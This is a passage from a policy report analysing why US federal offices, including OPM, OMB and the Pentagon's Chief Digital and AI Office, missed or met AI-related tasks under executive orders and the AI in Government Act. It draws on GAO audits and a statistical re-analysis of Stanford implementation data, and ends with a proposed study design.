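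## Named offices that fell short: the personnel agency and the Pentagon's AI office

OPM, the US personnel agency, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office both fell years behind on AI tasks that were clearly theirs. Officials at both offices knew this, so something other than unclear responsibility must explain the delays.

### Seven tasks for OPM

Federal agencies classify each civilian job under an occupational series, such as computer scientist. AI work had no series, which made it hard to count the people doing it. In the AI in Government Act of December 2020, Congress told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to identify the skills that AI jobs need, create an AI series or update an existing one, estimate how many employees each agency had in AI jobs, and forecast how many it would need in two and five years. The Act gave OPM 120 days to send Congress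 a plan and 18 months to do the work.

Executive Order 13960, signed the same month, gave OPM two more tasks. The agency had 45 days to list the government's rotation programs, which lend employees from one agency to another, and work out how these could spread AI expertise. It then had 180 days to report its recommendations. GAO checked progress in September 2023 and updated its findings the next year.

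| Task | Due | September 2023 | Mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and timeline for Congress | April 2021 | Done in December 2021 | Done |
| List of skills for AI jobs | June 2022 | Done in July 2023 | Done |
| AI job category, new or updated | June 2022 | Not done | Not done |
| Estimate of AI staff at each agency | June 2022 | Not done | Done |
| Two-year and five-year forecasts | June 2022 | Not done | Done |
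| List of rotation programs | January 2021 | Not done | Done in February 2024 |
| Report on how to use them | 180 days after the list | Not done | Done in February 2024 |

GAO found in 2023 that OPM had completed one task, partly completed another and not completed two. GAO counted four tasks because it treated the Act's skills list, job category, estimate and forecasts as a single requirement. If those are counted separately, OPM had finished two of seven tasks by September 2023 and six of seven by May 2024. It still missed every fixed deadline, including the one for the plan that GAO rated fully implemented, which reached Congress about eight months late.

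### OPM's reasons

OPM officials told GAO that competing legislative priorities had pushed their decision on the job category back to the summer of 2023. They also doubted that a single category made sense, because people in many occupations do AI work.

The Pentagon's data support that doubt. In late 2021 and early 2022, its Joint AI Center surveyed civilian employees who said they did AI work, and 93 replied. According to GAO, just over a quarter were operations researchers, and six other occupations, including computer scientist and meteorologist, accounted for between 5% and 10% each. The Pentagon does not treat the survey as representative. But a meteorologist who builds AI forecasting tools still needs a meteorologist's qualifications, and a general AI category might not require them.

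This argument addresses only part of what Congress asked for. The Act allowed OPM to update an existing occupational series instead of creating a new one, and OPM could estimate staff numbers regardless of how it classified the jobs. By May 2024 it had made the estimate and the forecasts without an AI series.

The rotation list was late for a different reason. OPM officials said they would write guidance on how agencies should identify and classify AI jobs, then settle the skills those jobs need, before asking agencies about their rotation programs. The order had asked for a list of programs within 45 days and did not require either of the earlier steps. Those steps also seem to have been unnecessary, because OPM later said it had asked agencies for the information in June 2023, a month before it finished the skills list.

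### What moved the work in 2023 and 2024

In February 2024 OPM published the rotation list and the recommendations in one memorandum. President Biden's 2023 order did not start this work, although it gave OPM several hiring tasks with short deadlines, which OPM was finishing in the same months. OPM had collected the rotation information and written the skills list, with help from OSTP, before Biden signed the order. In its late 2023 comments on GAO's draft, OPM also reported that it had already finished the staffing estimate and forecasts, but it gave the auditors no documents to prove it.

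GAO's audit may better explain OPM's progress. The audit began in April 2022, and OPM made most of its progress during it or within a few months of its end. OPM may also have been finishing close to its own schedule, since the plan it sent to Congress in 2021 laid out the work in six phases through fiscal year 2023, which ended in September 2023. The available dates are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the 2023 order may still have helped OPM to publish.

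The job category is more revealing because it was the only one of seven tasks that OPM left undone, and OPM had argued against it. OPM faced the same auditors and the same White House on all seven. It agreed fully with GAO's recommendations on the rotation programs but only partly with the one covering the job category. Disagreement may not be the whole explanation, since a new job series is also harder to produce than a list and would require agencies across the government to reclassify jobs. In April 2026 GAO still listed the job category recommendation as open, with a note from May 2024.

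If OPM was right about the category, the useful response would have been to tell Congress and ask for a change in the law. GAO's account includes no such request, only a decision that OPM kept putting off. Congress could not easily tell from the delays whether OPM was slow or had decided against the idea.

### OMB and the General Services Administration under the same directives

OMB's memorandum under the same Act was due on September 23, 2021, after a draft that June. OMB issued it two and a half years late, after Biden's order had set a new deadline. Until then, agencies could not write the plans the Act required. GAO marked those plans as pending at 20 agencies, so one named office had held up the same task at all of them. In May 2024 GAO kept its recommendation open because the memorandum still lacked the template for agency plans that the Act called for. Agencies had a template by that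 autumn.

GSA did far better. The Act required it to create an AI Center of Excellence to help agencies adopt the technology, and the 2020 order required it to set up an AI track in a fellowship program that brings outside technologists into government. GAO rated both requirements as fully implemented. But GSA had opened the center in the fall of 2019, more than a year before the Act, and had started the fellowship track in March 2020, nine months before the order.

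These two successes cannot be evidence that naming an office gets work done, because Congress and the White House had assigned GSA things it was already doing. OPM and OMB received new work, so comparing the three offices' completion rates would partly measure how much of the assigned work each office was already doing.

### The Pentagon's AI office

The Pentagon created its AI office in February 2022 by merging the Joint AI Center with its digital service and its chief data officer. *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*, which GAO published on October 14, 2026, describes the head of the office as principally responsible for developing and deploying AI across the department. That includes overseeing "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy.

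The Pentagon had assigned its Responsible AI program in detail. A February 2020 memorandum adopted ethical principles for AI, and another in May 2021 turned them into six priorities, called tenets. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort and assigned each one to particular organizations. The AI office writes guidance and policy, while the military services and defense agencies, known as components, do most of the work and staff it themselves. One of the first lines of effort that components finished was designating an official to lead Responsible AI.

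About four years later, the AI office's own records for April 2026 listed 29 of the 64 lines as incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's account of the GAO report. That leaves 35 finished, or 55%. This percentage counts every line equally, although designating a lead takes far less effort than building tools for testing weapons.

### Three people and a council without a charter

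In 2023 a Pentagon memorandum authorized ten Responsible AI positions in the AI office, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three, and its officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization. The department had by then counted 378 uses of AI, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials thought the real total was probably higher. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the office had very few people for such a large responsibility.

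The office also coordinates the components through the Responsible AI Working Council, which the Pentagon set up in 2021. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on managing AI risk. The council has no charter that sets out members' roles, responsibilities or how often they meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

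Officials said the council stopped meeting because other projects came first, which suggests that the office had people but used them elsewhere. Holding a meeting also takes little staff time. The published accounts do not establish that the office had too few people to continue. They do not say how many it had in late 2024, and the count of three comes from February 2026, more than a year after the meetings stopped.

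The pause left each component able to act alone but without access to what the others had learned. Officials at four components told GAO that they had run into difficulties that collaboration would have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other components while it built its own oversight system.

GAO also asked ten components about one AI use each between June 12 and August 14, 2025, when the council was inactive or just restarting.

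| Question about the selected AI use | Answers from ten components |
|---|---|
| Had the component set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | 9 yes |
| Had it taken steps to set up oversight activities in its guidance? | 7 yes |
| Would staff monitor the system continuously after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Did any of the system's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 no |
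| Had the component identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |

Ten uses chosen from at least 378 cannot represent the department, and some of the projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know how monitoring would work. Two of the obstacles that components described had nothing to do with coordination, and more frequent meetings would not have solved them. The Marine Corps lacked Responsible AI tools that worked on classified systems, and the Air Force could not see inside its suppliers' models.

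The tenets are also weaker than an order. Czyz told NPR that they were issued in a memorandum rather than a department instruction, the Pentagon's more formal type of rule. Components therefore risked little by neglecting the commitments that the AI office oversaw.

### Authority and support from above

The head of the AI office originally reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-highest official. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the Pentagon wrote in the memorandum ordering the move that the change would carry out the AI Action Plan's call to drive adoption. The office had previously shared AI duties with the under secretary, who led policy on AI research while the office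 led adoption and Responsible AI policy, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD Reveals More Details for New Chief Digital and AI Officer*.

Department leaders' priorities have also changed. The January 2026 AI strategy called for an "AI first" fighting force. It directed the AI office to bring existing policy into line with the strategy and stated that Responsible AI should use models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. In a speech that month, Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of slow "staffing and committee cycles" and argued that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". His speech discourages steps such as a council meeting or a review by an AI ethicist.

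This change cannot explain the earlier lapses. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth took office. The DoD Office of Inspector General had also found unfinished work by then, and in November 2024 it recommended that the AI office publish an implementation plan required by the department's 2023 AI strategy and get a directive and an instruction approved. The AI office neither agreed nor disagreed. GAO's 2026 report cites a directive that charters the office, so the office appears to have finished some of this work since.

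The AI office wrote the 2023 strategy itself, and GAO closed a 2022 recommendation as a result. The missing implementation plan had to explain how the office and the components would measure progress together. An office can draft a strategy mostly with its own staff, but it needs the components to agree on how to measure their performance.

The Pentagon accepted by email both of GAO's 2026 recommendations, which were to write a charter for the council and to address the staffing needs of the Responsible AI team. On October 22, eight days after the report, a GAO representative told NPR that the department had not yet made either change. The Pentagon did not reply when NPR asked when it would. Eight days is too short a time to judge the hiring, but the department can write a charter without new employees, so the charter will be a good early test of whether it means to follow through.

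### An unassigned task in the same department

The Pentagon also has to work out who belongs to its AI workforce. Its AI office led the effort to define that workforce under a February 2022 memorandum. But *Actions Needed to Improve DOD's Workforce Management*, which GAO published in December 2023, found that the department had no timeline for finishing the work and had not assigned responsibility for the remaining steps, such as tagging AI jobs in personnel databases, creating a qualification program and updating workforce guidance.

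In September 2021 the Joint AI Center interviewed 16 Pentagon organizations, and 11 said they had not begun AI workforce strategies, partly because the department had not defined that workforce. As in the volunteer's dilemma, they were all waiting for a definition that one office could write for everyone. By August 2023 the department had approved five AI "work roles", which describe the tasks and skills of a job and can span more than one of OPM's occupational series. Officials from 14 organizations had helped develop the roles in focus groups. But the department still could not count its AI staff until someone tagged jobs with these roles.

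According to GAO, the AI office shared this work with the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness, who oversees workforce planning; a board co-chaired by the Chief Information Officer, which approves changes to work roles; and OPM, which controls the occupational series. But the AI office had some authority of its own. In 2023 its head was a Principal Staff Assistant, and Principal Staff Assistants can assign responsibilities to the heads of other components. GAO recommended that the office use this kind of authority to assign the remaining steps.

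The Pentagon agreed only in part. It complained that GAO had confused work roles with occupational series, DefenseScoop's Brandi Vincent reported. GAO rejected the complaint, noting that the department had not explained the supposed confusion. In August 2024 the Pentagon sent GAO a plan to have the components designate managers for data and AI staff. It expected to finish tagging the jobs by September 2026, six months before its March 2027 target for designating the managers, who would be responsible for the wider effort. In the plan, the department also said the work needed more money.

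By September 2025 the department had given GAO no further information, and the recommendations were still open in May 2026. The Pentagon made more progress on GAO's third recommendation, which was for the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness to align a workforce plan with the department's strategy at the next annual review. It issued a revised plan, and GAO marked the recommendation as partly addressed because the plan still used inconsistent terms for AI staff. This recommendation required one office to revise a document it already had to review every year, while the other two required the AI office to obtain work from many organizations.

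The two programs give only mild support for assigning each step. The Pentagon made more progress on its Responsible AI work, where each of the 64 lines had an owner, but it had finished only 35 of them after four years. It had not completed the tagging, which had no assigned owner but was also short of money and depended on approvals from other offices.

### What each office lacked

The offices in these cases did not all lack the same thing.

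| Task | Staff or money | Authority over others | Agreement with the task | Consequence for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM's rotation list | Competing priorities | Enough to collect the information | Yes | None beyond GAO's criticism |
| OPM's AI job category | Competing priorities | Strong, since OPM defines the series | Partial | None beyond GAO's criticism |
| OMB's guidance | No reason given | Strong | Yes | None until the 2023 order |
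| Pentagon's Responsible AI program | 3 of 10 positions filled | Limited | Accepted, but speed came first | None beyond GAO's criticism |
| Pentagon's AI workforce steps | More money needed | Some, shared with other offices | Partial | None beyond GAO's criticism |

The last column hardly varies, so the lack of a penalty cannot explain why OPM finished its forecasts but not its job category. It probably matters more because it lets other weaknesses last. OPM could postpone a category it disliked, and the Pentagon could leave seven positions empty, because neither lost anything by doing so. NIST faced no obvious penalty over its 2019 standards plan either, but the plan was its usual kind of work, and NIST finished it early.

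Authority matters most at the Pentagon. More power over other agencies would have done little for OPM, which did not need another agency's permission to create a job category, or for OMB, which could issue its guidance whenever it was ready. More power might help the Pentagon's AI office, which relies on components to supply their own staff and carry out most of the plan, but an office with three people could not easily supervise them even with that power.

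GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's older recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. Such an order might have limited effect. Congress named OPM and OMB in the AI in Government Act and set deadlines for them, but both were late, by as much as two and a half years. A new law would probably work better if it also required the head of the Pentagon's AI office to report progress to Congress on fixed dates, because the Pentagon would then have to explain each delay to the body that controls its budget.

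## What the cases show when compared

Auditors, researchers and journalists have counted the results of at least eleven AI tasks or groups of tasks that US directives assigned between 2019 and 2025. The table shows how far each got.

| Task | Addressee | Deadline | Filed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan on technical standards (2019 order) | NIST | 180 days | Yes, one day early | Yes |
| Memorandum on regulating AI (2019 order) | OMB | 180 days | Yes, about 15 months late | Yes |
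| Plans for regulating AI (2019 order) | Agencies that nobody had listed | 180 days after OMB's memorandum | 5 of 41 after 18 months | No overall grade |
| AI use case inventories (2020 order) | Each agency | 180 days after guidance on the format | 20 of 20 large agencies by September 2023 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans to fix or retire AI systems (2020 order) | Each agency | 120 days after the inventory | 12 of 20, one an unapproved draft | 10 of 20 |
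| AI workforce tasks (2020 order and Act) | OPM | Mostly fixed dates in 2021 and 2022 | 2 of 7 by September 2023, 6 of 7 by mid-2024 | No separate grade |
| Management and hiring tasks (2023 order) | White House offices, OMB, OPM and GSA | Mostly fixed dates | 13 of 13, at least one late | 13 of 13 |
| Infrastructure risk assessments (2023 order) | Lead agencies on a public list | 90 days | 17 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
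| Compliance plans (2024) | Each agency, through a chief AI officer | 180 days | 24 of 24 large agencies, five of them late | No overall grade |
| Compliance plans (2025) | Each agency, through a chief AI officer | September 30, 2025 | About 13 of 24 large agencies | No overall grade |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Often a named lead | Few | 7 of 103 finished after 13 months, 54 in part | No separate grade |

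Named offices did not always finish on time. The same order gave NIST and OMB 180 days each, and NIST finished 15 months before OMB. Work also did not always stall when a directive addressed a class of agencies, since filing rates for those tasks range from 12% to 100%.

Auditors and researchers chose these tasks, sometimes because they were easy to check. A fairer comparison would start with every task in a directive, including the less interesting ones.

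### Forty-five requirements, checked one by one

Lawrence and colleagues listed every instruction in the 2019 order, the 2020 order and the AI in Government Act, such as "shall publish" or "shall consider". For each one they recorded who had to act, the required result, any deadline, and what could be learned about the instruction from public sources by November 23, 2022. They found 46 instructions and set one aside because its deadline had not passed.

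The researchers sorted the instructions into three types. "Time-boxed" requirements had a deadline, "open-ended" ones required a result but set no deadline, and "ongoing" ones, such as treating AI as a research priority, usually had neither a deadline nor a definite product. A task with a deadline counted as implemented even if it was finished late. If the researchers found no evidence that a task had been done, they usually marked it as not implemented when the directive required a public result and as unknown when it did not.

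| Directive | Implemented | Not implemented | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 9 | 1 | 13 | 23 |
| 2020 order | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| All three | 12 | 7 | 26 | 45 |

The article is inconsistent about these totals. Its text gives 11 implemented requirements, but the detailed lists in the appendix give 12, which matches the 27% in the text. One summary table also has two column headings swapped, so the implemented share appears under "not implemented".

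### Sorting the tasks by who received them

The Stanford team reported its results by directive and type of deadline, but its lists also allow a comparison by addressee. The sorting below and every calculation based on it are this report's own.

The text of the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) shows who received its 23 tasks. GAO's 2023 audit names the recipients of most tasks in the other two directives. A task counts as assigned to a named office if the directive gives it to one identified office, official or standing body, such as the Select Committee on AI. All other tasks count as assigned to a class of agencies. The numbers in this table are section numbers from the directives.

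| Directive and addressee | Implemented | Not implemented | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order, named office | 5(a)(i) (two tasks), 5(c), 6(a)–(b), 6(d) | None | 5(a)(ii), 5(d), 7(b), 7(c), 8(a)–(b) |
| 2019 order, class of agencies | 4(a), 4(b)(i), 4(b)(ii), 5(b) | 6(c) | 2, 4(c), 5(a), 5(a)(iii), 5(a)(iv), 5(a)(v), 7(a), 8(c) |
| 2020 order, named office | 5(a), 7(a) | 4(b) | 6 (publish a list of interagency bodies), 7(b), 7(c) |
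| 2020 order, class of agencies | None | 5(e) | 2(b), 4(a), 4(c), 5(b), 5(c), 5(c)(i), 5(d), 6 (take part in those bodies), 8(c) |
| Act, named office | 103 (create a center) | 104(a), 105(a), 105(b) | 103 (run the center) |
| Act, class of agencies | None | 104(c) | None |

The researchers could verify 8 of the 21 tasks that went to named offices (38%) and 4 of the 24 that went to classes of agencies (17%). The share was higher for named offices under each directive, at 5 of 10 tasks against 4 of 13 for classes of agencies in the 2019 order, 2 of 6 against none of 10 in the 2020 order, and 1 of 5 against none of 1 in the Act.

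A Fisher exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. Suppose the 12 implemented tasks were scattered at random among the 45. The probability that exactly *k* of them would fall among the 21 named-office tasks is

*P*(*k*) = C(21, *k*) × C(24, 12 − *k*) / C(45, 12),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For *k* = 8 this gives 7.5%. Adding every other outcome that is no more likely than this one gives about 18%. Chance alone would therefore produce a result at least this unusual about once in every five or six tries, which is too often to rule chance out.

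The answer also depends on some debatable choices.

| Tasks compared | Named offices | Classes of agencies | Probability of so unusual a result by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 45, as sorted above | 8 of 21 (38%) | 4 of 24 (17%) | 18% |
| Section 5(b) moved to named offices | 9 of 22 (41%) | 3 of 23 (13%) | 5% |
| Three general duties left out | 8 of 21 (38%) | 4 of 21 (19%) | 31% |
| Only tasks with a deadline | 7 of 17 (41%) | 0 of 9 (0%) | 6% |
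| Only tasks without a deadline | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 15 (27%) | 100% |
| Only tasks with a known result | 8 of 12 (67%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 100% |

Section 5(b) of the 2019 order tells six officials to give AI work priority on their supercomputers. It counts here as a class task because each official had to act separately and nobody led the group, although the order lists them by title instead of describing them. Reclassifying this one task changes the result from unremarkable to borderline. The three general duties are sections 2(b), 4(a) and 4(c) of the 2020 order, which GAO's list does not include. They concern how agencies in general should use AI.

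Even these percentages overstate the strength of the evidence. The test treats every task as independent, but five of the 24 class tasks are steps in making and using the same inventory, and a few offices hold most of the named tasks.

| Named office | Tasks | Implemented by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | 6 | 3 |
| Select Committee on AI | 4 | 1 |
| OPM | 4 | 0 |
| GSA | 3 | 2 |
| Chief Information Officers Council | 2 | 1 |
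| NIST | 1 | 1 |
| National security adviser | 1 | 0 |

The results for named offices therefore depend heavily on which offices the drafters named. Two of the seven, the Select Committee and the Chief Information Officers Council, are committees of agencies. Leaving them out hardly changes the rate, which becomes 6 of 15 (40%).

### Most of the gap is missing information

The researchers could not determine the status of 17 of the 24 tasks assigned to classes of agencies (71%) and 9 of the 21 assigned to named offices (43%). If all of these unverified tasks were done, the classes of agencies would have the higher completion rate, at 21 of 24 (88%) against 17 of 21 (81%). The rates would be equal if each group had done about 77% of its unverified tasks. The public evidence from 2022 is therefore not enough to show which group completed a larger share of its tasks.

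GAO's 2023 audit answers some questions that Lawrence and colleagues could not, because GAO can ask agencies for documents that outsiders never see. On those questions, GAO found that the large civilian agencies had compiled inventories and designated responsible officials, but that OPM had neither listed the government's rotation programs nor reported on how to use them. GAO also found that only half of the large civilian agencies had full plans to fix or retire systems.

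GAO also counted some of the reported failures as completed. The Stanford team marked OPM's plan for Congress as not implemented, but GAO found that OPM had delivered it in December 2021. By late 2023, GAO had accepted OMB's roadmap and the publication of the inventories.

| Source of the results | Named offices, all tasks | Classes, all tasks | Named offices, known results | Classes, known results |
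|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, November 2022 | 8 of 21 (38%) | 4 of 24 (17%) | 8 of 12 (67%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| With GAO's 2023 findings added | 10 of 21 (48%) | 7 of 24 (29%) | 10 of 14 (71%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

When GAO's findings are included, tasks assigned to named offices and tasks assigned to classes of agencies have almost the same success rate among those with known results. Including the findings somewhat favors the classes, because GAO looked only at large civilian agencies and smaller ones did worse. It also gives agencies another year. But the eight tasks that changed status moved in both directions, and they don't suggest that the tasks with still-unknown results would favor named offices.

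### The odds that every agency complies

Named offices seem to have done modestly better than agencies in GAO's audit. The offices had fully implemented 6 or 7 of their 12 requirements (50% or 58%). The count is uncertain because GAO's text and table differ on whether OMB had finished its roadmap. Of the 22 agencies GAO assessed, 10 (45%) had met all of their requirements.

One of these percentages is a share of tasks, while the other is a share of agencies that completed every task. Counted by task, the 22 agencies had fully implemented 74 of 88 requirements, or 84%. The agencies had an average of four requirements each. If an agency has an independent 84% chance of meeting each of four requirements, its chance of meeting all four is about 50% (0.84^4 ≈ 0.50). We would then expect about 11 of the 22 agencies to have met every requirement, and 10 did.

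The same arithmetic applies across agencies, as the earlier example of 23 agencies showed. These are the results for 24 agencies that act independently.

| Chance that each agency complies | Chance that all 24 comply | Average number that comply |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79% | 23.8 |
| 95% | 29% | 22.8 |
| 90% | 8% | 21.6 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 19.2 |

For an even chance that all 24 comply, each agency would need to be about 97% reliable.

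Agencies often share a template or late guidance, so they tend to succeed or fail together. This makes universal compliance more likely than the table suggests. In 2024, all 24 large agencies published compliance plans. If they had acted independently, the chance of all 24 publishing would have been less than 5% unless each had at least an 88% chance of doing so.

The 84% does not show that agencies outperform named offices, though. A quarter of the 88 requirements were only to designate an official, and all 22 agencies had done so. Without those, the rate falls to 52 of 66 (79%). The figure for named offices also depends on how GAO divided the work. It counted NIST's plan as two requirements, one to write it and one to consult people about it, but counted four of OPM's workforce tasks as one. Counting the plan as one requirement and the tasks as four gives named offices 7 of 14 (50%).

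### Agencies that had to wait

The widest gap in the re-sorted data is between named offices, which succeeded in seven of 17 tasks with deadlines, and classes of agencies, which succeeded in none of nine. But the named offices also had an advantage, because none of their tasks had to wait for another office to finish something, while seven of the nine class tasks did. Agencies could not write regulatory plans until OMB issued its memorandum, or begin the official inventory until the Chief Information Officers Council published the format. Three other tasks had deadlines counted from the inventory. The 2019 order also required agencies to carry out a security action plan, but only after the national security adviser had organized its drafting and the president had approved it.

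Agencies could begin only two of the nine class tasks immediately. One was to consider ways to improve data that AI researchers wanted, and the other was to designate responsible officials.

The Stanford team marked three class tasks as not implemented: the regulatory plans, the publication of inventories, and the plans that agencies owed under the AI in Government Act. All three followed late work by a central office, and agencies could not write the plans under the Act because OMB had not issued its memorandum. The Stanford list therefore counts OMB's delay twice, once as OMB's failure and once as the agencies'. Without the second entry, the agencies implemented 4 of 6 tasks with known results, or 67%, the same rate as the named offices' 8 of 12.

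When a directive gives work to many agencies, a late central office can still delay them, because someone usually has to supply a common format. Drafters can reduce the delay by attaching the format to the directive or by setting a fixed date for the agencies, as Biden's 2023 order did for the infrastructure risk assessments, though quality may suffer.

### One document against many duties

The two groups also received different kinds of work. On a rough count, 15 of the 21 named-office tasks required a document, such as a notice, memorandum, report or list, compared with about 8 of the 24 class tasks. The remaining class tasks were to "consider", "explore", "prioritize" or "identify opportunities", which an agency can do without producing anything a researcher could find.

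A single document is also easier to check. The researchers needed to find only one file to verify NIST's plan, but for the regulatory plans they searched in four ways for each of 41 agencies and had to decide what counted. Homeland Security, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had each published an AI or data strategy that covered some relevant material, but not in enough detail to qualify.

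For each of the four class tasks that the researchers did verify, a central body had gathered the evidence in one place. Three of these tasks required agencies that fund AI research to give AI priority, include it in their budgets, and report their plans and spending. Agencies had to send this information through an existing research coordination program, which published it in a yearly supplement to the president's budget. The fourth was the supercomputer task, for which a government website listed six computing resources that AI researchers could use.

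That suggests a simpler remedy than appointing a lead for every task. A directive can leave the work with each agency and name one office to collect and publish the results. Publishing them would at least show which agencies had filed, and would probably make more of them file. The record does not show whether agencies gave AI research more money because of the reporting or would have done so anyway.

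The Stanford totals also weight every task equally, so "provide technical expertise" to a White House council counts as much as a rulebook for regulating AI. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge this but judged that several of the most important requirements had still not been met.

### Deadlines, staff, oversight and timing

One way to weigh the other explanations is to look at cases in which the recipient stayed the same and the result changed.

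| Recipient | Better result | Worse result | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB | 2024 memorandum on the 150th day | 2019 order's memorandum about 15 months late | Closer White House attention and earlier work to build on |
| OPM | All four of its own hiring tasks in GAO's 2024 audit | 2 of 7 workforce tasks by September 2023 | White House attention, and tasks closer to OPM's usual work |
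| Large agencies | 24 of 24 compliance plans in 2024 | About 13 of 24 in 2025 | Attention, staff cuts, turnover and a shutdown |
| Agencies covered by the 2020 order | 17 of 22 large ones with an inventory in 2022 | None of 56 others | Staff and OMB oversight |

Naming cannot explain any of these differences, because in each row the directives addressed both sides in essentially the same way. The gaps are also larger than the 21 percentage points between named offices and classes of agencies in the Stanford data. Naming may still have an effect, but other conditions can clearly outweigh it.

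Deadlines made almost no difference overall in the Stanford data. The researchers verified 7 of the 26 tasks with deadlines (27%) and 5 of the 19 without (26%). Lawrence and colleagues note that tasks with deadlines and definite products did better within the two executive orders, while agencies missed all four deadlines in the Act. Named offices did better with a deadline (41%) than without (25%), though only four named tasks had no deadline. Classes of agencies did worse with one, probably because most of their deadlines depended on guidance that came late. A deadline seems to help most when the recipient can start immediately and someone will ask about the task on the due date.

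Lawrence and colleagues blame weak capacity most, with vague orders making it worse. They cite an estimate that fewer than 2% of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60% went into industry. They also cite a study of 22,000 regulations in which Bolton, Potter and Thrower found that vacancies, short staffing and heavy workloads slowed the rules a president most wanted.

The capacity argument is plausible, but the study did not measure staff or budgets at any agency. It inferred low capacity from poor results, which other causes could also produce. Low capacity also doesn't explain well why small tasks went undone, such as OSTP's list of covered agencies. Staff shortages better explain why products were incomplete or had little effect, as with the plans to fix or retire systems, which require someone to examine each system.

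Incentives can sometimes make up for a weak mandate. Commerce's weather and ocean agency had no stronger order than the department's other agencies, but it listed 36 AI uses, far more than the rest of the department. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that it may have been showing the public why it deserved more money for AI, which it received.

Oversight is the best-supported explanation for whether agencies file, partly because large agencies filed far fewer compliance plans in 2025 than in 2024. Lawrence and colleagues also took the late inventories, nearly all from large agencies under closer OMB supervision, as a sign that White House leadership mattered.

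The effect of oversight is hard to isolate because it usually comes with other help, such as the template that agencies had in 2024. Oversight can also improve measured compliance without improving the work. Lawrence and colleagues warn that if the things they tracked "become ends in themselves", those things will no longer show whether agencies are prepared.

**Political timing.** The researchers verified 9 of 23 tasks from the 2019 order (39%) but only 2 of 16 from the 2020 order (13%), which Trump signed after losing the election. This fits the earlier suggestion that agencies neglect policies they expect a new president to drop. But when the researchers checked, agencies had had 45 months to carry out the 2019 order and less than 24 to carry out the 2020 order. Political timing also cannot explain why large agencies filed inventories and small ones did not, since all of them had the same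 change of president.

### A study that could settle the question

A better study would start with a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in the Stanford data (38% against 17%), with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a study needs about 64 tasks in each group. The Stanford data has only 45 tasks, split into groups of 21 and 24.

Two existing lists would help. Stanford HAI has separated Biden's 2023 order into 150 requirements, but most name a lead, so there may be few class tasks to compare. GAO's 2025 list of 94 requirements covers five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda, and records the responsible party for each. It includes only requirements with work still under way or to come, so a study of past performance would miss the tasks that offices had already finished. Researchers could follow the 94 from now on.

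Moving one task in the Stanford data changed the conclusion, so someone should sort the tasks by how clearly they assign responsibility before anyone looks up the results. Two people working separately would be enough, with a rule for disagreements. They should use the text of each directive because summaries can mislead. For example, the White House fact sheet on the June 2026 order assigns the protection of federal computer systems to "appropriate agencies" and only then identifies the Secretary of Homeland Security as one of them.

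The study would also need to record the conditions that usually accompany a named office.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Joint or parallel task | Most arguments predict that vagueness does more harm to joint tasks |
| Product required, if any | Researchers can verify a document more easily than a duty to "consider" |
| Date fixed or dependent on another office | A late central office can make every agency late |
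| Whether the office already did similar work | GSA and NIST succeeded at work they knew |
| Money and staff for the task | Shortages may explain incomplete products |
| Who receives the result and whether it is public | Someone has to notice a failure |
| President and date of signing | Agencies may expect a new president to drop the policy |

For parallel tasks, researchers should record one result for each agency and then compare shares. They should record when a product first existed instead of giving a single yes or no, and check separately whether it was complete and whether it had any effect. If a president revokes a directive, researchers should stop tracking its unfinished tasks at that point and not count them as failures. GAO would be well placed to run the study because it can see nonpublic documents, though OMB and OSTP declined to meet with its auditors for the 2025 review.

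Comparing similar tasks could still mislead, because drafters may name offices they already expect to do well. Only an experiment can remove that doubt, and OMB could run two without withholding anything agencies are entitled to.

In one experiment, OMB would send every small agency the usual instructions for an inventory or compliance plan. A random draw would decide which agencies also got a letter addressed to their chief AI officer, stating that the task applied to them. A second draw would decide which agencies got a notice that OMB would call on the due date. Because the draws are independent, every agency would help test both the letter and the call. About half of the 51 smaller agencies in the 2024 compliance study responded. With two groups of about 25, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, roughly a rise in the response rate from 49% to 84%. Agencies file inventories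 every year, so OMB could repeat the draw and pool the results.

The other experiment would test joint tasks. Federal councils often have several guides or training courses to produce. The council of chief AI officers could randomly assign some to a named lead agency and the rest to its members as a group, with the same deadline and reviewer for all. If having a lead raised the completion rate from 50% to 80%, the experiment would need about 36 products with a lead and 36 without to detect the effect reliably, which might take several councils and several years.

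The explanations predict different results.

| Main cause of stalled work | Named lead for a joint product | Letter confirming coverage | Notice of a follow-up call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agency waits for another | Large gain | Little change | Some gain, if the caller asks each member about its share |
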